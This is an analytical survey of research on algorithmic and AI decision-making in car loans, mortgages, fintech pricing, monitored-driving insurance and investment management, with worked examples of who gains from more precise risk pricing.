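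### Where the software's lead was largest

Jansen and colleagues found that human underwriters did worst compared with the software on difficult cases. Some people had expected them to do best there, because experience and a conversation with the dealer might reveal information missing from the numbers. The study divided borrowers into thirds by credit score and by debt-to-income ratio. The table shows the software's lead in profit ratio, in percentage points.

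| | High debt-to-income | Medium debt-to-income | Low debt-to-income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low credit score | 5.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Medium credit score | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| High credit score | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

The machine's lead over human underwriters was about twice as large for the riskiest borrowers as for the safest. Jansen and colleagues say humans and machines performed similarly on low-risk, simple loans, but this is hard to reconcile with the machine's 2.6-point lead among borrowers with high scores and low debts.

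Jansen and colleagues also measured the complexity of each loan. Using loans from before the experiment, they estimated how far off a default prediction was likely to be for each type of borrower, and called a loan complex if the expected error was large. The software's advantage over human underwriters grew with complexity. Once they had accounted for complexity, a higher risk of default did not increase that advantage further. Borrowers who will very likely default are easy to judge, and people judge them about as well as a formula does.

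Underwriters' incentives are another explanation, and the best evidence comes from a rule about loan size. For risky borrowers, the lender restricts loans of more than 125% of the car's value. Above that limit, an underwriter needs an exception and has to charge more, which makes the bid less likely to win. Human underwriters approved an unusually large number of loans just below the limit. These loans were 6.5 percentage points more likely to default within three years than other human-approved loans of nearly the same size relative to the car's value. The software's loans had no such increase in defaults, and just below the limit its profit ratio was 7.5 points higher than the underwriters'.

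An underwriter who is paid per contract has good reason to offer a risky borrower an attractive rate on a loan worth 124.9% of the car's value, because she can win the loan and stay within the limit. Jansen and colleagues also checked whether underwriters had inflated car values to bring loans under the limit, and found no sign of it.

Indarte asks whether complex loans are also easier to manipulate. If so, automation's larger lead on those loans could reflect bad incentives as much as the limits of human attention. A lender can address limited attention with software, but it might fix bad incentives by changing how it pays underwriters. The experiment did not include a group of underwriters on a better pay scheme.

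### The missing applicants

Only 7% of applications to this lender became loans. The lender rejected some of the others and lost the bidding for the rest, so no one can observe how those applicants would have repaid its loans. Almost every study of lending has this gap, which affects the results.

Having data only on approved loans makes the random assignment harder to check. Researchers normally confirm that the two groups were alike at the start, but approved loans already reflect the decisions being studied. If the software's borrowers have lower credit scores, either the assignment wasn't random or the software chose differently. Indarte therefore wanted to see the characteristics of rejected applicants, or at least a comparison of features that should not influence underwriting. The published appendix has one such comparison, which shows that the racial make-up of a dealership's neighbourhood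 did little to predict whether the software or a person had approved a loan.

Profit per loan can also be misleading. A system that accepts only the safest applicants might earn a high profit on each loan but less in total. A better measure is total profit divided by the number of applications, counting each rejection as zero. In this experiment, the software and the underwriters made about the same number of loans, so the two measures probably agree. But near the end, the software received more than half of the applications, so it may have made slightly fewer loans per application.

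The most serious gap concerns rejected applicants who would have repaid. A lender can estimate how many there are by approving a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject. This is expensive because many of them will default, but the sample need not be large. A cheaper method is to check rejected applicants' credit-bureau records a few years later, since many will have borrowed elsewhere, though on different terms.

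### When the economy changes suddenly

All the loans in the experiment date from before the pandemic. A model learns from past borrowers, so it may fail when new borrowers face different conditions. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) examines US new-car loans from 2018 to 2022, using public records that show whether a person or an automated system approved each loan.

Lenders normally approve clean applications automatically and send doubtful ones to staff, so a simple comparison of default rates would favour the software. Khoei avoided this problem by studying two lenders, Nissan and Volkswagen, whose use of automated approval rose sharply at certain credit scores. At Nissan, it jumped by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. Borrowers who score 719 and 721 are nearly identical, so any difference in their default rates probably comes from how the lender handled their applications. Khoei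 therefore used the credit-score threshold as an instrumental variable. The estimated effect of automation is roughly the change in the default rate at the threshold divided by the jump in automated approval.

Khoei found no significant difference between automated and human decisions on loans made before the pandemic. Among loans made after it began, automated ones were 3.6 percentage points more likely than human-approved ones to default within a year, 9.1 points within two years and 14.3 points within three.

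These numbers are startlingly large, given that only 2.7% of all loans in the sample defaulted within three years, and their direction is more believable than their size. They apply only to borrowers whose treatment depended on the threshold. In the main calculation, crossing a threshold changed the chance of automated approval by less than 9 percentage points and raised the default rate by only about 1 point. Dividing the second number by the first produces a much larger estimate, but it magnifies any error equally. If the lenders also changed some other policy at those scores during the pandemic, automation would appear to have more than ten times the effect that the other policy actually had.

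Khoei's second comparison gives more plausible figures, but other factors could more easily have affected them. It compares lenders that automate nearly everything, such as Capital One and Ford Credit, with lenders that also use human underwriters, such as Toyota and Ally. After the pandemic began, three-year defaults at the automated lenders rose by 2.6 points relative to the others. The increase was concentrated among borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores or large loans relative to the car's value. In the auto-loan experiment, which took place in calmer times, automation had its largest benefits among similar borrowers.

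Khoei argues that human underwriters understood that payment holidays and government cheques had temporarily raised credit scores, and that some industries were about to lay people off. Human-approved loans became smaller and shorter compared with automated ones, which fits this account, but the records do not show what the underwriters were thinking. The gap narrowed in the third year, which Khoei attributes to lenders updating their models with new data.

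If software prevents 1.6 defaults per 100 loans in normal years but causes 2.6 more in a crisis, and every default costs the same, the software would do worse overall only once crisis loans reached almost 40% of the total. The figures come from different markets, so this is only an illustration. A lender might still keep some underwriters for a crisis, because heavy losses in a single year can bankrupt a lender that would survive the same losses spread over a decade. This protection is limited, though. Lenders with both systems moved only 2.6% of their loans from software to people during the pandemic, probably because they could not train new underwriters quickly.

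### What people add to a model's recommendation

Many lenders have a model recommend a decision and a person make the final one. The argument for this arrangement is that a person can use soft information that the model lacks. In *Machine + Man* (2019), Costello, Down and Mehta ran a randomised trial with 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. The companies subscribed to Credit2B, a service that scores customers with a neural network and recommends a credit limit for each. Costello is on the service's advisory board.

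In November 2018, half of the companies got an on-screen slider and were invited to raise or lower a customer's limit if they had information about the customer that the model lacked. Over the next two months, late payments fell 13% more at these companies than at the others. The companies with the slider moved credit from some customers to others without lending more in total.

The improvement came almost entirely from private firms with no social media accounts. The slider made no measurable difference for customers that were publicly traded or active on social media. Costello and colleagues conclude that a good model already captures what is publicly known, and that people help only with the most obscure borrowers. They did not register these subgroups in advance, so the pattern is less certain than the overall result.

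Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, companies given discretion through the slider had more late payments. But their total orders grew much faster, so they may have deliberately accepted the risk to win business.

The trial measured the effect of a little more discretion over a very short period. It did not compare people with a machine, because companies without the slider could already depart from the recommendations to some extent. The average loan in the data differed from the recommended limit by 62%.

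*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a Chinese small-business lender that used loan officers until 2020 and then a fully automated system. In 2023 the lender brought officers back, partly because a new cap on interest rates prevented it from charging risky borrowers more. Its model uses gradient boosting, a classical machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees, and draws on more than 20,000 variables. After the model makes a recommendation, an officer talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and then decides.

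In 2024 the officers lent 27% more per loan than recommended, charged 14.5% instead of 18.2%, and gave borrowers eight months longer to repay. The model had rejected about 61% of the loans they approved. On average, their changes raised profit by only 0.2% of the amount lent, and reduced profit on 43% of loans.

Even this small benefit is uncertain, because no one knows what would have happened if the lender had followed the model. Chen and colleagues had to assume that borrowers would have defaulted equally often on the model's terms. When the model rejected an applicant, they assumed that the lender would have lent the money to others at the previous month's average rate. Both assumptions leave out any losses the model would have avoided by spotting people who would not repay. The distortion may be modest here, because the lender almost always recovers the principal, sometimes by contacting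 borrowers' relatives and business partners. But when few loans go bad, lending more is nearly always profitable, and the officers' gains came mainly from loan size. The calculation also omits the officers' salaries.

In the study, officers' decisions were more profitable when their notes recorded relatives willing to help with repayment, the prospects of the business, or the reason for a lawsuit or an unusual movement of cash. The gains were at most about 0.5% of the amount lent. Officers from the same town as the borrower did worse by 1% of the amount lent, and those who had fallen behind their colleagues in approvals did worse by 0.7%. The largest shortfall, 1.5%, was on loans to borrowers who also owed money to other lenders. Chen and colleagues believe that officers in these cases trusted their own judgement when the model was better at handling the figures.

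In July 2024 the lender began to base officers' pay on defaults as well as the number of approvals. Afterwards, family support and business prospects contributed more to profit, and hometown ties reduced it less. But officers lost more money on cases where the model had the advantage, perhaps because they felt more responsible and overruled it more often.

Distrust of a model can also be useful. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question the AI's recommendations. Chen and colleagues found that officers who asked for documents the model had already processed made worse decisions, which suggests that questioning the AI works best when the officer's doubts come from something the model has not seen.

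None of these studies tested a large language model as an underwriter. Such a model could reduce the officers' remaining advantage, because much of what they learn in an interview becomes text once they write it down. Chen and colleagues used BERT, an early language model, to sort the officers' notes by topic. A fair trial would randomly divide applications among the existing model alone, the existing model with a language model that reads or conducts the interview, and the existing model with a loan officer. It would count salaries and computing costs, and follow every loan for at least two or three years. Lenders do not yet have repayment records that long for systems they introduced in 2025 or 2026.

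## Working out who gains from more precise risk pricing

The auto-loan experiment measured one lender's profit, so it could not show whether better predictions made borrowers as a group better off or only moved money between them. The answer depends on who borrows at each price.

### Two kinds of borrower

Suppose that half of a lender's customers default with a probability of 2% and the other half with a probability of 10%. Each borrows $1,000 for a year. Defaulters repay nothing, and the lender pays nothing for the money it lends. Competition forces it to charge a rate at which it just breaks even:

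- break-even rate = 1 ÷ (1 − default probability) − 1

A lender that cannot tell the two groups apart faces an average default probability of 6% and charges everyone about 6.4%. If a model separates them perfectly, the lender charges the safe group about 2.0% and the risky group about 11.1%.

If everyone takes out the same loan whether the lender charges one rate or two, the model only transfers money from risky borrowers to safe ones. At the single rate, a safe borrower repays $1,043 on average, allowing for the small chance that she repays nothing, and a risky borrower repays $957. Each loan costs the lender $1,000, so each safe borrower subsidises a risky one by $43. Separate rates end this subsidy, but society as a whole loses whatever the model cost to build.

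Now suppose safe borrowers will pay no more than 5%, while risky borrowers will pay up to 15%. At 6.4% the safe borrowers won't borrow, so the lender has only risky customers and must charge them 11.1%. The model lets the lender offer the safe group 2.0%, and they borrow. Each of them values the loan at $1,029 (98% of $1,050), which is $29 more than it costs. This is an allocative gain, and nobody loses, because the risky borrowers were already paying 11.1%.

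Precise pricing can also create value by preventing loans that are worth less than they cost. Suppose safe borrowers will pay up to 10% on a $1,000 loan, risky ones will pay up to 8%, and everyone borrows at 6.4%. A risky borrower has a 90% chance of repaying, so the loan is worth only $972 to her (90% of $1,080), including any benefit she gets from defaulting. When precise pricing raises her rate to 11.1%, she stops borrowing, which saves society the $28 difference. She loses about $15, and the safe borrower who had been subsidising her gains $43.

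### A lender with market power

Suppose, as in the earlier case, that safe borrowers will pay up to 5% and risky ones up to 15%, but the market has only one lender. Without the model, the lender does best by charging 15% and lending only to the risky group, earning $35 on each loan. A rate of 5% would attract both groups, and it would lose $26 on each pair of one safe and one risky loan. With the model, it still charges risky borrowers 15% but also lends to safe ones at 5%, earning $29 on each of those loans. The total gain to society is the same as under competition, but the lender keeps all of it.

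The table shows what changes, per pair of borrowers, when the lender gets the model.

| | Safe borrower | Risky borrower | Lender | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone borrows either way | +$43 | −$43 | $0 | $0 |
| Safe borrowers pay at most 5% | +$29 | $0 | $0 | +$29 |
| Risky borrowers pay at most 8% | +$43 | −$15 | $0 | +$28 |
| Safe borrowers pay at most 5%, single lender | $0 | $0 | +$29 | +$29 |

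The same data can also show which equally risky borrowers would accept a higher rate. If the single lender learns that half of its safe borrowers would accept 6%, it can raise their rate, which is a transfer like the one in plan C. But if it mistakenly offers 6% to someone who would pay at most 5%, she turns the loan down and society loses $29.

*Coarse Screening* (2026) derives a general version of this result for a seller who can investigate buyers before naming a price. If the seller's best single price shuts some buyers out, investigation raises total welfare, because the seller can then offer some of them a lower price. If everyone was already buying, investigation lowers total welfare, because the seller then prices some people out. The seller does at least as well in both cases, so its willingness to pay for data is a poor guide to the data's value to society.

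Competition between lenders does not guarantee a good outcome either. A lender rarely knows how many others have already rejected an applicant, since credit scores in the United States and Britain do not show recent applications. As the other lenders get better at spotting bad risks, the applicants still looking for a loan become riskier. *The (Mis)use of Information in Decentralised Markets* (2025) proves that, as a result, giving every lender better information can reduce the total gains from lending.

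In US car lending, the transfer was far larger than the efficiency effect. US credit bureaus must delete the record of a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on its type, and lenders then lose a useful predictor of default. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* summarises research on the effects. When the record disappears, the borrower's credit score rises by 17 points, her interest rate falls by about 0.23 percentage points, and she borrows $18 more. Deletion moves about $19 million a year to people with past bankruptcies and costs society about $598,000. On the blog of ECGI, a corporate-governance research institute, the researchers put the loss at 3 cents per dollar transferred.

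The loss is small because borrowers hardly change how much they borrow, as in the first row of the table. Data used to decide whether someone gets a loan at all could affect efficiency much more.

### Machine learning in US mortgages

A better model spreads out risk estimates that an older one had bunched together, so some borrowers look safer than before and others riskier. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) studied how these changes would differ across racial groups in the US mortgage market.

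They used two methods to predict defaults on about 10 million mortgages made between 2009 and 2013. One was a logit model (logistic regression), the traditional method used in many old scorecards. The other was machine learning, mainly a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They counted borrowers as winners if the random forest gave them a lower default probability than the logit model did.

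About 65% of White non-Hispanic and Asian borrowers were winners, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers, according to the Stone Centre's short account of the study, *Predictably unequal?*. These shares don't show how much anyone gained, because a borrower whose estimate barely falls counts the same as one whose estimate halves.

A flexible model could have produced the gap in two ways. It might infer a borrower's race from a combination of permitted variables and use it to predict default, which Fuster and colleagues call triangulation. Or it might capture the link between finances and default more accurately, by detecting combinations of factors that a simple formula misses. Fuster and colleagues found that this added accuracy explained most of the gap. If so, a regulator who stopped lenders from inferring race would leave most of the gap in place.

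Fuster and colleagues built a model of competing lenders to turn predictions into interest rates. In it, machine learning lowers rates for the groups that already paid less, but it also lets some people in disadvantaged groups get a mortgage for the first time. The result is partly a transfer and partly an allocative gain. The evidence for the allocative gain is weaker because everyone in the data already had a mortgage, so they had to infer how rejected applicants would have repaid. The lenders in the model are also hypothetical, so no borrower paid these rates.

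Better algorithms may do little for people whose credit records are uninformative. In *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), Blattner and Nelson trained a logit model and two machine-learning models on data from about 365,000 mortgage applicants. They also tried fitting a separate model to each group and giving smaller groups more weight in training. According to *Credit Scores* (2024), Blattner and Nelson concluded that sophisticated models don't help marginalised borrowers much, because the main problem is what those borrowers' records contain.

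*Credit Scores* reports a more hopeful result. Its model for predicting default ranked borrowers more accurately than a standard credit score did, and the improvement was largest among people with the lowest scores. The baselines differ, though. A new model can easily beat a commercial score and still do little better than a simpler model trained on the same records. People with low scores are also not the same group as racial minorities, even if the two overlap.

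### An audit of 79,251 fintech loans

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined the interest rates people actually paid on 79,251 three-year personal loans made in 2019 through a US online platform, which approves and prices loans without human involvement. Lenders are not allowed to ask personal loan applicants about race or gender, so the platform estimated race from surnames and addresses, and gender from first names.

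The audit relies on an idea from the economist Gary Becker. If a lender estimates risk correctly and wants the same return on every loan, all groups of borrowers should be equally profitable. A group that yields more has paid too much for its risk. Coots and colleagues measured profit by the internal rate of return, the yearly interest rate at which the repayments received are worth the amount lent.

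Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with between 8.3% and 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to women returned 9.1%, compared with 8.3% for men. These returns suggest that Black borrowers and men got cheap loans relative to their risk, while women got expensive ones.

Comparing default rates would have been simpler but misleading. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose risk of default is below 10%. If most people approved in one group have a risk near 9% and most in another have a risk near 2%, the first group will default far more often, even though the lender applied the same rule to both. Returns are a fairer comparison because the higher interest rates that riskier borrowers pay should make up for their extra defaults.

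A profit gap can appear even when a lender has made no mistake. This platform set higher return targets for riskier loans, so a safer group would have been less profitable by design. But its targets for Black borrowers and men were among the highest, so this policy should have made their loans more profitable. Black borrowers and men may also have shopped around more and accepted only good offers. Coots and colleagues used later applications to estimate the returns if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first requested, and the gaps remained. That estimate relies on extrapolating from people who borrowed to people who turned down their loans.

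The more likely cause is error in the risk model. The platform would not release its own risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained a substitute model on the same inputs. The substitute underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. The platform's prices were consistent with this, since among people charged the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men.

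They then added race and gender to the substitute model, which US law forbids lenders to do, and the errors disappeared. Approvals would have fallen by 3 percentage points for Black borrowers and risen by 1.5 points for women, and Black borrowers' average interest rate would have risen by 0.8 points. But the model rated a defaulter as riskier than a non-defaulter 66.7% of the time, barely up from 66.5%. Because the correction adds so little predictive power, it would mostly redistribute money between groups.

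The audit covers only the price of loans that people received. A lender could refuse qualified Black applicants at random, price the remaining loans correctly, and pass the test. A profit gap by itself also doesn't show whether the lender made a mistake or used market power. If women were less likely to compare offers and the lender charged them more for that reason, their loans would also be more profitable. Coots and colleagues consider it a strength that the test doesn't distinguish the two, because US courts accept differences in creditworthiness as a reason for unequal loan terms but have rejected "market forces" as one.

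The timing is another weakness, because three-year loans made in 2019 came due during the pandemic, when job losses and government payments may have affected groups differently. Other research has found credit scores that underestimate risk for Black borrowers and overestimate it for women with subprime credit, so the pattern probably isn't unique to these years, though its size may be.

### Monitored driving

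Car insurers can influence customers' risk by monitoring how they drive, whereas a borrower's risk is mostly settled by the time she applies for a loan. Many US insurers now track speed, braking and night driving through phone apps or the car's data connection, and premiums can fall by as much as 30% or 40%, according to Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy*.

The most detailed study of the economics, Jin and Vasserman's *Buying Data from Consumers* (2021), covers an earlier version of the technology. It uses a large US insurer's records of more than a million drivers from 2012 to 2016. New customers could let a plug-in device monitor their driving for up to six months. Those who did received an immediate discount, which averaged 4.6%, and a later adjustment based on how they drove. That adjustment averaged a 7% discount and lasted as long as they stayed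 with the insurer. The insurer did not share the driving data with its rivals.

**Safer driving.** Drivers who accept monitoring may already be safer than others, so Jin and Vasserman compared the same drivers during and after monitoring. They then subtracted the change over the same months among drivers who were never monitored. Monitored drivers had about 30% fewer claims while the device was in the car. Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2017), in *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking*, also found that monitoring made driving safer.

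Drivers might have hidden small accidents while the insurer was monitoring them. Jin and Vasserman reduced this risk by focusing on liability claims, which involve another party. Monitoring probably would not improve everyone's driving as much, since people who volunteer may find it easier to change how they drive. The effect also faded once the device was removed, so a one-off trial improves safety for only a few months.

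Monitoring also helps insurers sort drivers by risk more accurately. The volunteers were still safer than other drivers after monitoring ended. Over the next six months, the fifth with the best scores had 60% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, and the fifth with the worst scores had 40% more. Such differences show up slowly in ordinary claims records because the average driver files a liability claim only once in ten years.

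Sorting creates value only if it changes what people buy, as in the loan example. Here it changed little, because safe drivers already had the compulsory liability insurance. Monitoring raised the amount of cover people bought by only 0.28%.

To find out who gained, Jin and Vasserman estimated a model of how drivers choose insurers and simulated the market without monitoring. They also simulated a market where the insurer sets its discounts to maximise profit, and one where it must share its driving data with rivals. The table gives the results in dollars per year, averaged over all drivers, including the large majority who declined monitoring.

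| | Drivers | The insurer | Its rivals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual programme, compared with no monitoring | +11.6 | +7.9 | −6.2 | +13.3 |
| Profit-maximising prices, compared with the actual programme | +4.7 | +14.7 | −11.0 | +8.4 |
| Compulsory data sharing, compared with the actual programme | +2.2 | +2.8 | −2.1 | +2.9 |

The programme raised the insurer's profit by almost a quarter, but rivals' losses equalled more than three quarters of that gain. Only the insurer knew how safe its drivers were, so it could attract the safe ones by undercutting rivals and still earn a higher margin on them. An analyst who saw only this insurer's accounts would have greatly overstated the benefit to the industry.

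When Jin and Vasserman removed safer driving from the simulation, the total gain fell from $13.3 to $4.8. Nearly two thirds of the benefit came from fewer accidents, and the rest from matching prices to risk more closely. The totals are net of the programme's cost of $35 per monitored driver. The researchers valued accidents at what insurers pay out, so the totals omit injuries and delays that no claim covers.

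Unmonitored drivers paid nothing extra in these figures, because the insurer left their prices unchanged when it introduced the device. A company with more market power might have charged drivers more for refusing. In the simulation, the most profitable surcharge was only 2.7%, because drivers who disliked monitoring could switch insurers. The insurer did better with an initial discount of 22%, and recovered the cost by later giving safe drivers discounts about a fifth smaller than those it actually gave.

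Jin and Vasserman warn that forcing the insurer to share its data would hurt drivers, because rivals would poach the safe ones and the insurer would pay fewer people to sign up. The warning holds when sharing is compared with profit-maximising prices, which leave drivers $2.5 a year better off. Compared with the prices the insurer actually charged, sharing leaves drivers $2.2 better off, although part of that gain comes from letting the insurer improve its own prices at the same time. The simulation also assumes that rivals never start monitoring programmes, but by 2017 insurers with more than 60% of the market offered one, which should have eroded the first insurer's advantage.

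### The objection that precise pricing destroys risk-sharing

People buy insurance because they don't know what will happen to them, including whether they will turn out to be a bad risk. Suppose that half of all drivers have a 2% chance of causing $1,000 of damage in a year and half have a 10% chance. If an insurer prices the two groups separately, they pay $20 and $100, but if it prices them together, everyone pays $60. Someone who does not yet know her group expects to pay $60 either way, but most people would prefer the certain $60 to an even chance of $20 or $100. Precise pricing removes this protection against turning out to be a bad risk. If a model could predict every accident, insurers would charge each driver the full cost of her own, and insurance would protect nobody.

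The calculations earlier in this section leave out this loss because they start after people have become safe or risky. From that point, a transfer from risky to safe drivers adds up to zero, even if everyone would have voted against it beforehand.

Credit cards provide evidence that the protection has some value. The CARD Act, a 2009 US law, limited lenders' ability to raise a borrower's interest rate when they learned something new about her. Nelson (2025), in *Private Information and Price Regulation in the US Credit Card Market*, estimates that price differences between borrowers shrank by a third. Rates fell for risky borrowers and those least sensitive to price. They rose for others, and more than 30% of the safest subprime borrowers now faced rates above what they were willing to pay, like the safe group in the loan example that chose not to borrow at 6.4%.

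Even so, borrowers gained on average at every level of credit score. Part of the gain was a transfer from lenders, whose profits fell. The rest was insurance, because a borrower could keep a good rate after her finances worsened. Nelson found that the result depended on lenders' high margins before the law. In a market with thin margins, lenders would have less profit to give up, and the same restriction could price out more safe borrowers than it protects.

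Defenders of precise pricing reply that safe customers will not stay in a pool that overcharges them. *Credit Access and Mutual Risk Sharing* (2025) models a mutual, a lender whose members own it and share the proceeds of one another's projects. Once outside lenders can see who is safe, the safer members may leave to avoid subsidising the rest. The mutual's existing borrowers then lose as a group, but people it had turned away get their first loans, and their gains can exceed those losses.

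This reply is weaker where the mutual can change its terms or the law requires people to have insurance. In the model, a mutual that can revise its terms can always keep its safer members, for instance by admitting fewer risky applicants. Drivers cannot leave the liability market without giving up their cars, so a government could require a common price there without losing the safe drivers.

A better argument for precise pricing is that a common price gives people no reward for being careful. Most of the gain from monitored driving came from drivers who changed their behaviour, and an insurer that ignored the data would have lost that gain. This argument supports charging more for things people control, such as speeding and hard braking, but not for an inherited illness, because a higher premium cannot make the customer healthier.

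The drivers Jin and Vasserman studied also seemed fairly relaxed about risk, since uncertainty over future premiums had little effect on whether they accepted monitoring. But the model assumes that drivers already know how likely they are to have an accident. Its $13.3 gain therefore leaves out the loss from finding out that one is a bad risk, which is the loss the objection is about.

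## Testing AI in investment research and fund management

The insurer that monitored its customers' driving gained mostly at its rivals' expense. Share trading is even closer to a pure transfer, because an investor's alpha, the return above what the risks taken would normally earn, comes largely from other investors' returns. Better forecasts can therefore make one fund's clients richer without making investors richer as a group.

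### One investor's gain and another's loss

Sharpe (1991), in *The Arithmetic of Active Management*, divided investors into passive and active. Passive investors hold every share in proportion to its market value, as index funds do, so they earn the market return before costs. Active investors hold any other mix of shares. The two groups together own the whole market, so the average active dollar must also earn the market return before costs. After costs it earns less than the average passive dollar, because research and trading cost more than copying an index.

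Suppose a market contains $100 billion of shares, index funds own half, and the market returns 8%. Index funds and active investors, as groups, each earn 8% before costs. One active manager with $5 billion then buys an AI system and earns 2 percentage points more, or $100 million. The market still returns 8%, so the other active investors, who hold $45 billion, must together earn $100 million less. If the system costs $20 million a year in computing and staff time, investors as a whole are $20 million worse off.

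Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, objects that Sharpe's sum holds only if the market portfolio never changes. Companies issue and buy back shares, and index providers add and drop companies, so even index funds have to trade. Active managers as a group can profit from those trades, perhaps enough to justify their fees. Some of that profit is another transfer, this time from index funds. But when a company sells new shares, somebody has to judge what they are worth, and good judgement produces an allocative gain by steering money towards companies that will use it well.

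In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained why investment research must be profitable. Suppose it costs $1 million to find out what a company is really worth. If the share price already reflected that value, nobody could earn back the $1 million, so nobody would do the research, and the price could not reflect it. Prices must therefore stay wrong by enough for researchers to recover their costs by trading. More researchers join in until each earns about $1 million from trading, which just covers the cost.

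If AI cuts that cost to $200,000, the first investor to use it still earns about $1 million and keeps $800,000. The theory predicts that this advantage will fade as others copy the method and trading profits fall towards $200,000 each. Prices also become more accurate, and people who trade for other reasons, such as a retiree selling shares to pay for a new roof, lose less to better-informed traders. This benefit should last, but it would not appear in any fund's accounts.

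### Measuring a manager's skill in dollars

Alpha is a percentage, so it says little about how much money a manager makes. Berk and van Binsbergen (2014), in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, proposed a measure in dollars:

- value added = assets under management × (return before fees − benchmark return)

The benchmark is what clients could have earned elsewhere, for example in index funds. Two hypothetical funds show the difference.

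| | Small fund | Large fund |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | $100m | $10bn |
| Return above benchmark, before fees | 3% | 0.6% |
| Value added per year | $3m | $60m |
| Fees | $1m | $60m |
| Left for clients | $2m | $0 |

The large fund has a lower alpha than the smaller one but takes twenty times as much money from the market, all of which its manager keeps. Berk and van Binsbergen found that investors recognise skilled managers and give them more money. As a fund grows, its manager runs short of good ideas and the percentage return falls, so skill shows up mainly in the fund's size.

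The average fund's value added was about $3.2 million a year. Berk and van Binsbergen define value added as what a fund extracts from capital markets before its manager takes a fee, although the Investment Adviser Association's *Measuring Active Managers' Value Added* (2019) describes it as value "for investors". A few very successful funds raise the average. According to CXO Advisory, the mean was $270,000 a month and the median was −$20,000, so at least half of the funds destroyed value.

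Value added excludes what the manager spends on analysts, data and computers, so replacing analysts with software changes value added only if it changes the fund's return.

### An AI analyst with thirty years of old portfolios

Ed deHaan, Chanseok Lee, Miao Liu and Suzie Noh simulated what mutual funds could have earned by making better use of public data. Their "AI analyst" is a random forest, the same classical method researchers used to predict mortgage defaults. *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks* (Walsh, 2025) describes how it worked.

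The researchers trained the model on data from 1980 to 1990, linking 170 public variables to later share returns. They then gave it the actual holdings of about 3,300 US share funds between 1990 and 2020. Each quarter the model sorted shares into ten groups by expected performance and replaced weak holdings with similar but more promising ones. If a holding looked especially bad, the model moved the money into an index fund. At the end of the quarter the researchers recorded the result, restored the manager's real portfolio and started again. They retrained the model every year on all the data to date, according to CXO Advisory's *"Hire" an AI Analyst?* (2025).

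Human managers earned an average alpha of $2.8 million a quarter, and the model's changes to their portfolios added $17.1 million. The altered versions beat 93% of managers over the lifetimes of their funds. The model relied mostly on simple variables, such as company size and trading volume, but combined them in complicated ways.

Nobody traded these portfolios, and prices in the simulation did not react to the model's orders. If 1,000 funds had used the model at once and each had gained $17.1 million a quarter, other investors would have had to lose about $68 billion a year. Noh accepts that if every investor had the tool, "much of the advantage would go away". The standard version of the random forest dates from 2001, so no manager could have used it in the first decade of the test.

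The researchers did not subtract the cost of data, computing and staff from the gain, because they used the gain to estimate that cost. DeHaan told McKenna (2025), in *This Stanford professor built a 'Terminator' AI fund manager*, that the $17.1 million represents money that managers missed because they could not afford the people and technology to find it. By this reasoning, hiring enough analysts to do the same work would have cost a fund at least as much as it gained. Alternatively, managers may have had too little incentive to look, or may not have been able to earn the simulated returns in a real market.

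Part of the improvement came from picking fewer individual shares. When the researchers let the model run whole portfolios, it put an average of 42% of the money into index funds, which any manager could have done without AI.

### Analysts' forecasts against a machine's

*From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared the accuracy of human and machine forecasts, not the money they made or saved. A model trained on company disclosures, industry trends and economic indicators predicted share returns better than most human analysts. It did best where information was plentiful and easy to read. People did better with companies that were in financial distress or had many intangible assets, such as patents and brands, where knowledge of the institution matters more. Loan officers had a similar advantage with obscure borrowers.

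The researchers then added the analysts' forecasts to the model's inputs. IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023) reports that the combined model beat 57.8% of analysts' forecasts, outperformed the original model in most years and made fewer extreme errors. A model no better than the analysts would beat about half of their forecasts, so 57.8% is a modest lead. The figure also doesn't measure how much more accurate the model's forecasts were.

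This combination saves no labour because the model needs the analysts' forecasts as an input. An employer has to pay for both, and the accuracy figures don't account for salaries or the cost of data and computing. Analysts narrowed the gap once "alternative data", such as satellite images or card spending, became available and their employers had built up AI skills.

### Hedge funds that use ChatGPT

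Hedge funds are private funds for institutions and wealthy people, and few of them disclose which software they use. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, inferred it from their trades. They gave ChatGPT transcripts of companies' quarterly calls with investors and asked 14 questions about each, such as whether the company expected its revenue to rise. For every hedge fund company and quarter, they then calculated:

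- reliance = share of portfolio changes explained by financial data and ChatGPT's answers − share explained by financial data alone

The data cover 644 hedge fund companies from 2016 to the third quarter of 2024. An estimated 21% of them had adopted generative AI in 2022 and close to 60% in 2024. A survey of 33 hedge funds showed a similar trend.

After ChatGPT's underlying model appeared in 2022, funds that relied heavily on AI began to earn more. According to the abstract, adopters earned 2–4% a year more than non-adopters, but the calculation compares a fund at the 75th percentile of reliance with one at the 25th, so it does not strictly compare users with non-users. Large, older hedge funds and those that already employed AI specialists gained most. Mutual funds and other investment companies had no measurable gain, though they could buy the same tool.

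Sheng and colleagues calculated these returns by taking the shares each company disclosed at the end of a quarter and measuring what they would have earned over the next one. Clients did not receive these returns, which leave out bets on falling prices, trades within the quarter, trading costs and fees. They also leave out the AI specialists' pay, which matters because the gains were largest at funds that employed them.

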